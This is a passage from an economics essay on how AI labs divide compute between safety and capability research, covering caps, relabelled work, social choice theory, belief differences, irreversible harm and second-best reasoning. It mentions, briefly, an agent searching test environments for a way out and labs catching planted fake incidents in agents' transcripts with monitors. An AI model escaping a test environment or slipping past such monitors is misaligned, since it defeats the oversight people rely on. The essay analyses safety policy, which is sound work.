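This objection is an argument against moving a lot of money quickly, but not against slowing capability research. Even a small field learns more if it has more time before each new model. Gan finds that when nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, taking safety compute from capability research is always better than taking it from customers. The extra compute adds little knowledge in that case, but the delay still helps. If safety researchers are the bottleneck, a planner should rely more on a cap on capability research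 and less on a minimum share for safety.

### The problem of relabelled work

Any rule about shares gives labs a reason to describe capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen point out on their project's site that this can happen without anyone trying to deceive the auditors, because researchers who need compute will naturally stress what a borderline project could do for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic says it plans its compute as a single pool instead of workload by workload, so it would have to set up new accounts before anyone could enforce such a rule.

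The damage from relabeling depends on how tight the cap is. Suppose a lab relabels capability research worth 6% of its compute, which is about the error that Dean and Larsen think auditors could achieve with extra checks. Under a 15% cap, capability research then actually gets 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress runs at about 61% of its original speed instead of 52%, so most of the slowdown remains.

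The August proposal leaves 5% of compute for everything except customers and safety research. Under that split, the same amount of relabelling would more than double capability research, speed up software progress by over 40%, and shrink actual safety research from 25% of compute to 19%. Compulsory publication is meant to prevent such relabelling, but it would also force labs to publish safety research that attackers could use, unless that research was exempt. Labs could then use any exemption to hide capability research.

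Rules that are harder to evade may also match society's goals less precisely. A planner with perfect information could adjust the safety share every month, but a real regulator might do better with a crude cap that auditors can check, even if it sometimes stops worthwhile research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing, and expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

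## Where does the comparison with a social welfare optimum fail?

When we call a lab's mix allocatively inefficient, we compare it with the mix that ranks highest on a social welfare function. That comparison can fail because people disagree about the function or the risks, because small improvements don't lead to the best mix, because nobody can undo a catastrophe, because rivals stay careless, or because a single lab is the wrong thing to judge.

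### Whose welfare function?

Abram Bergson introduced the social welfare function in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed it in a 1947 book. Their function combines people's actual preferences with a set of value judgements to rank every possible outcome. The value judgements come from outside economics, so two planners can agree on every fact about AI and still choose different mixes of safety work if one cares only about total wealth and the other cares most about the poor.

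In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could derive a social ranking from people's preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the modern form of his five conditions for such a procedure. It must work for any combination of individual rankings. It must always produce a ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree. No single person's preferences may always prevail. The social ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

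Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. If three people vote on whether a lab should give safety 6, 20 or 30 of its 100 units of compute, a majority could prefer 6 to 20, a different majority 20 to 30, and a third majority 30 to 6.

| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks safety work achieves little | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| Ben thinks it achieves nothing below 30 units | 30 | 6 | 20 |
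| Cleo wants 20 and would rather have too much than too little | 20 | 30 | 6 |

Ana and Ben prefer 6 over 20, Ana and Cleo prefer 20 over 30, and Ben and Cleo prefer 30 over 6. Whichever mix the lab chooses, a majority prefers another.

The cycle depends on Ben thinking a half measure is worse than a token one. If he preferred 20 to 6, everyone would like a mix less the further it was from their favourite in either direction, and 20 would beat both alternatives. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with preferences like these and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite always wins. So people can want very different amounts of safety without causing a cycle.

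Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a Bergson-Samuelson welfare function. Such a function has to rank outcomes only for the preferences people actually have, while Arrow's independence condition restricts how the ranking may change when preferences change. But the theorem doesn't help in choosing a welfare function.

Arrow's procedures also ignore how strongly people feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner may need more information, such as welfare measures that can be compared between people. If 30 units would save Ben's life and Ana and Cleo would barely notice, a planner who can compare their gains will choose 30. Jones's calculation makes such comparisons in money, valuing every life at $10 million.

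Future people are harder to include. Arrow's framework starts from a fixed list of people, but an AI catastrophe could determine whether later generations exist. Some people count those missing lives as an enormous loss, while others think nobody can be worse off for never having existed. Counting one future generation nearly doubled the best level of spending in Jones's baseline. Counting ten on the same terms would multiply what is at stake by 21.

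Planners can also disagree about how to weigh harm that falls unequally. Suppose moving some compute to safety costs well-off customers $10 million in lost convenience but spares the patients of poorly defended hospitals $8 million of harm. A planner who adds up dollars will reject the move, while one who gives the patients double weight because they are worse off will approve it.

The best reply is that people who disagree about the ideal mix can still agree that a particular mix is poor. The table shows how people with different values would judge an increase in safety's share of the lab's compute from 5.9%, the figure in the original worked example, to 10%.

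| Worth of a unit of safety, in units of capability | Best safety share | Gain from moving to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the lab's own view) | 5.9% | −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 12.6 |

Someone who wants a safety share of 8% and someone who wants 80% would both approve the move, and they don't have to settle their disagreement until the lab has gone further. But some people might not approve if they value safety as little as the lab does, as they might if they expect great benefits from capability.

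Another reply does without a welfare function. In the worked example, outsiders could pay the lab 4 to move to a 20% share. That is more than the lab would lose and less than the outsiders would gain, so no one would have to weigh one person's interests against another's. But future people can't pay, and many would think it unfair to make hospital patients pay a lab not to endanger them. If no one pays, the move leaves the lab worse off, and the planner again needs a welfare function to judge it.

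### Same values, different probabilities

People with identical values will choose different mixes if they disagree about the risk. Suppose everyone agrees that a unit of safety is worth one unit of capability if advanced models turn out to be dangerous, and nothing if they don't. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 50% will value a unit of safety at 0.5 and want a 20% share for safety. Someone who puts it at 25% will want 5.9%, and at 5%, about 0.2%.

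The lab in the worked example might therefore care about outsiders as much as society does, but consider danger half as likely as society does. Whether its mix is inefficient then depends on whose probability is right. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses the planner's probabilities to judge welfare. A lab could object that it knows its own models better than any planner does.

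Their paper examines why taxes may not solve the problem. The usual remedy for an external cost is to charge the company for the harm it causes others. In their model, this works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk and the developer can pay. It fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose releasing a model would earn $10 billion, but would do $100 billion of damage to others if the model turned out to be dangerous. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, so it expects $20 billion of harm and opposes the release. The developer puts the chance at 5% and expects to pay $5 billion in damages, so it releases the model even though it is liable for all the harm.

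The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the harm, and a high enough charge would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues also let developers test a model on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it widely, and it is hard to set a tax that leads developers to choose the right number of test users.

The best size for a test depends on the expected future gain from what it might reveal, divided by the expected harm from exposing one more person to the model now. An optimistic developer expects a larger gain and less harm, so it wants a bigger test. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer whose estimate of this ratio is twice the regulator's will run a test four times as large as the regulator would choose.

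To correct this with a tax, the regulator would have to charge each developer according to its beliefs. Optimists would pay more, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate would leave some tests too large and others too small.

A limit on the number of testers avoids the problem. In the model, every developer is at least as optimistic as society and bears less of the harm, so every developer wants a test at least as large as the best one. They therefore all test up to the limit. The regulator then looks at the results and approves or forbids a wider release, without ever having to know what the developer believes.

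The result applies to ordinary taxes that rise in proportion to the number of users. A tax that confiscated all revenue above the limit would work equally well, but it would in effect be a limit. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out racing. In a 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found approval or mandatory testing insufficient and favoured combining testing with liability, so the best remedy depends on the assumptions. Zhao (2025), in *Optimal Tax under Dispersed and Distorted Beliefs*, adds that when the people who pay a corrective tax also respond to one another, differences between their beliefs can reverse what the tax should do.

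Different beliefs also weaken the argument that a change must be good if everyone involved wants it. Suppose two labs each think they have a 70% chance of winning a $100 billion prize, and racing costs each of them $60 billion. At least one lab is wrong, because their chances can't add up to 140%. But each expects to gain $10 billion, so both want to race, and together they will spend $120 billion to win $100 billion.

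Evidence can reduce disagreement about risk. A test can show that a model is good at breaking into computers, whereas two people who disagree about how much future generations matter may never settle the question. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before a wider release. Some beliefs about risk will still differ widely, because no safe test can show how likely a global catastrophe is. Even then, in the numerical example above, everyone who puts the probability of danger above 25% wants the lab to give safety more than 5.9%.

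### When the first steps achieve nothing

The condition for the best mix compares the cost of one more unit of safety with its benefit. This comparison can give the wrong answer if safety work achieves little until there is enough of it. For example, closing nine of the ten ways out of a test environment may do almost nothing to stop an agent that searches for the tenth.

Suppose that in the worked example, safety work brings no benefit below 30 units of compute, a benefit worth 40 units of capability at 30, and no further benefit above that.

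| Compute for safety | Capability | Benefit of safety work | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 97.0 | 0 | 97.0 |
| 20 | 89.4 | 0 | 89.4 |
| 29 | 84.3 | 0 | 84.3 |
| 30 | 83.7 | 40 | 123.7 |
| 40 | 77.5 | 40 | 117.5 |

A lab that starts at 6 units of safety work and adds one more loses about half a unit of capability and gains nothing. The same is true of every step up to 29. By the marginal test, the lab should cut its safety work to zero, even though 30 units would be far better than zero or 6.

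Moving from 6 units of safety work to 30 reduces capability by about 13.3 units, so it is worthwhile if the benefit is larger than that. Thirty units is the best choice only if the benefit is larger than 16.3, the capability lost in moving from zero to 30. If the benefit falls between those figures, 30 units is better than 6, but no safety work is better still.

Cautious experiments would also mislead the lab. If it doubled its safety compute to 12 units for a year and saw no improvement, it might conclude that safety work isn't worthwhile.

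Such thresholds are common in economics because many projects have fixed costs. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, calls these costs ubiquitous and gives the examples of developing a product and setting up a distribution network. Fixed costs create gaps or dents in the production frontier, so it no longer bulges smoothly outward.

With many thresholds, however, falling just short still brings much of the benefit. For example, keeping one person on call at every hour of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Four people would already cover 160 of the 168 hours, so the fifth adds only eight hours of coverage.

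Uncertainty can also make the marginal test useful again. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60 units. Each extra unit of compute then has a one in sixty chance of reaching it, so its expected benefit is 40/60, or about 0.67. The lab should keep adding units until the next one would reduce capability by that much, which happens at about 44 units and gives the lab a 73% chance of reaching the threshold.

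Society still has a best mix even when there is a sharp threshold at a known point. To find it, the planner has to compare complete plans, such as 0, 6 and 30 units, instead of taking one step at a time.

### Losses that nobody can undo

A production frontier describes what a lab can make now. The lab's choices today also affect what it can make later, so the best mix for this year may be a poor choice over ten years.

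Labs can use fast growth to defend a small safety share. Suppose two labs start with 100 units of compute. One uses 6% of its compute for safety and doubles its total every year. The other uses 20% for safety, but its models sell less well, so its compute grows by only 50% a year. In the first year they use 6 and 20 units for safety. By the sixth year they use 192 and 152, so the lab with the smaller share is doing more safety work.

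But a catastrophe could come before then, and a later increase in safety work can't make up for earlier neglect if society doesn't survive that long. With a 10% risk each year, the chance of getting through the first five years is 59%. The lab with the larger share also does more safety work over the first six years, a total of 416 units against 378.

Irreversible harm also changes the value of waiting. Suppose a new model would bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe, and there is an 8% chance that it is dangerous. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a tenth. In the table, a dangerous model causes permanent harm of 900, or harm of only 90 if the lab can stop it by withdrawing the model after a year.

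| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 100 | −900 | 20 |
| Wait a year and find out | 90 | 0 | 82.8 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 90 | −900 | 10.8 |
| Release now, withdraw if dangerous | 100 | −90 | 84.8 |

A planner who compared releasing now only with never releasing would approve the release, because its value of 20 is more than zero. Waiting a year is worth four times as much if the lab uses the time to find out whether the model is dangerous. If the lab could withdraw the model after release, releasing it now would be slightly better than waiting.

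Waiting is justified only if the lab learns something, which is why Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. With these numbers, the lab would have to catch at least 13% of dangerous models through a year of safety work to justify the delay.

Economists have reached different conclusions about how fast to deploy AI, depending on how they assume people learn about its risks. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who tentatively conclude that slower deployment is probably better. In their model, as Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, people learn about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. Joshua Gans instead assumes that people learn by using it, and finds that this can justify faster adoption if adoption can be reversed. In Guerreiro and colleagues' own model, the best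 policy for an irreversible release is to allow it if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, because nothing people learn from the release can inform a later decision.

A planner can include all this by comparing whole sequences of choices, as Gan's model does when it allocates most of its compute to safety early on. Irreversibility makes the best mix harder to calculate, but it is also a reason to lean towards safety, because a lab can change course after a year of spending too much on safety but can't undo a catastrophe.

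Lipsey has a more serious objection. He distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, and companies that develop new technology face uncertainty. Two labs with the same goal and the same information may choose different research, and nobody can show in advance which choice is better. Lipsey concludes that economists therefore can't even define an efficient allocation under these conditions.

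Lipsey still thinks that economists can give useful advice if they ask narrower questions, such as how to cut pollution by a given amount at the lowest cost. He recommends aims that are more "parochial" than the welfare of a whole community. The equivalent for a lab might be to find the cheapest way to catch 90% of the fake incidents that its staff plant among its agents' transcripts. With such an aim, people can say that one safety programme is better than another without knowing the best mix for society.

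### If rivals stay careless

Even a lab that knew its ideal safety share might do harm by moving to it unilaterally. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained how in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). To be efficient, an economy must meet certain conditions, such as prices that equal marginal costs. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents society from meeting one of these conditions, the others are "in general, no longer desirable", as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) quotes them. Many economists had assumed that meeting one more condition would always help.

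One of their examples concerns a small country that makes one good and imports two others, say tea and coffee. Suppose the government can't remove a tax on coffee. If coffee were untaxed and there were no other distortions, the best tax on tea would be zero. But the coffee tax already makes people drink too little coffee, and if tea were untaxed, they would drink it in place of coffee. If each good can partly replace the others, the best tax on tea is above zero and below the tax on coffee. If the second import is instead something people consume with coffee, such as sugar, the government should subsidise it. If people consume it with the home-made good, the best tax on it is higher than the tax on coffee.

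A careless rival is like the tax on coffee. Suppose two labs are equally likely to build the most powerful model. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the more careful lab builds it and 20% if the careless one does, so the total risk is 15%. Now the careful lab raises the share of its research compute that goes to safety from 6% to 20%. This lowers the risk to 6% if that lab builds the model, but it also slows the lab down.

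| Careful lab's chance of leading | Careless lab's risk if it leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (before the change) | 20% | 15% |
| 45% | 20% | 13.7% |
| 30% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 30% | 17%, after it copies the new safety methods | 13.7% |

The change reduces total risk as long as the careful lab keeps at least a 36% chance of leading. Below that, the careful lab's own model becomes safer but total risk rises. If the careless lab also uses the new safety methods, total risk can fall even when the careful lab loses its lead, which is a reason to publish the methods.

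By the formula Tadepalli uses, if the careful lab cut capability research from 94% to 80% of its research compute and kept the same amount of labour, its software progress would slow by about 7%, or 25 days a year. That could decide a race between labs that are a few weeks apart, but it would matter much less if one lab were a year ahead. Rivals may also slow down in response, as they do to some extent in Gan's model. So the second-best argument is a good reason to check who would gain the lead, but a weak justification for a small safety share in general.

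It also doesn't apply where one lab's decisions don't affect its rivals. Better protection for customers' conversations might take some staff and very little compute, and would hardly change who leads, so a lab can improve work like this without waiting for others. Lipsey accepts that second-best problems don't arise between unconnected parts of an economy, though he knows of few real cases where economists have shown that two parts are unconnected.

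Some economists have defended following the ordinary rules anyway. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that people who don't know which way to depart from a rule should follow it, because a wrong guess would do more harm than a right one would do good. This assumes that each further departure does more damage than the last. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) disputes Ng's conclusion, and Lipsey's 2007 paper gives an example in which the damage grows more slowly after a certain point. Ng's argument also has limited use here because people often know which direction to go. A careful lab in a close race worries that it will lose the lead by raising its safety share, not by lowering it.

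The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a way to keep the idea of getting close to an ideal, which is to describe outcomes only by things that are valuable in themselves. If more of each is always better, the best outcome we can achieve is plausibly also the one closest to the ideal. People's chances of being harmed and their gains from AI matter in this way, but a lab's safety share does not. A planner should therefore try to get close to the ideal on harm and gains, even if that leaves one lab's safety share far from its ideal.

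### Is a lab the right thing to judge?

Allocative efficiency is a standard for a whole society's output, and a lab is only one producer. A bakery can make no shoes without being inefficient, because society needs the right total of bread and shoes, and specialised companies may be the best way to get it.

Safety work could be specialised in the same way. Suppose a lab uses 6 of its 100 units of compute for safety, and an independent institute uses all 18 of its units for safety. Safety then gets about a fifth of their combined compute, close to the best share in the worked example, even though the lab's own share is still 6%. Universities and other organisations outside the three largest labs already write most of the safety papers at leading conferences.

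This defence covers only work that outsiders can do. An institute can invent a monitoring method but can't run it on a lab's internal tests without access, and only OpenAI could have acted on the alert it received in June. The total amount of safety work may also be too small. In that case the lab's share is part of the problem, though someone else may be able to make up the shortfall with fewer resources.

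The lab's owners also never agreed to maximise social welfare. If a law lets a factory pollute, the fault may lie with the law. Similarly, a small safety share may mean that society has given labs poor incentives, not necessarily that their managers are doing their jobs badly.

Anthropic is a partial exception because it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

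Balancing interests is different from maximising their total, and the filing's description of the duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. In the worked example, each unit of safety brings outsiders a quarter of a unit of value, which the lab ignores. The table shows what the lab would choose if it gave outsiders some weight.

| Weight on benefits to outsiders | Lab's safety share |
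|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| A tenth | 7.0% |
| A half | 12.3% |
| Full | 20% |

A board could call any of the last three a balance. The stated purpose doesn't settle which one qualifies, because it includes both developing advanced AI and doing so responsibly.

The company's structure does let some people choose a different mix. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders' company will have 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. These arrangements let Anthropic give up profit for safety, but they don't ensure it gives up the right amount.

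Anthropic's public-benefit status makes it fair to ask how the company weighs outsiders' interests, a question an ordinary company could more easily dismiss. But that status doesn't legally require Anthropic to choose what a social planner would.

### Which failures defeat the comparison?

A planner with a welfare function and all the facts, including what every safety project would achieve and how every rival would respond, could work around a threshold, account for irreversible harm, and tell a lab whether its restraint would help a careless rival. Disagreement about risk would disappear. The optimum is therefore still meaningful, though these problems make it hard to find. The same is true of joint production, which changes the shape of the frontier without removing the best point on it.

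Real planners don't have those facts, and Lipsey argues that under uncertainty some of them don't exist in advance. I think this defeats any claim to know that the right share is, say, 17%, but not the claim that a lab should have acted on a particular warning or run a monitor it already had.

The dispute over values is different because facts can't settle it. Without an agreed welfare function, there isn't a single best mix for a lab to fall short of. It is still possible to compare particular mixes, but only when every welfare function that people seriously defend ranks them the same way. A move from 6% to 10% might meet that condition, but a move from 20% to 50% probably wouldn't.

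A lab's safety share alone cannot show that the lab is allocatively inefficient, because the lab is only one producer. The comparison still makes sense for the AI industry together with the universities, institutes and governments that also do safety work, because society bears the results of their combined mix.
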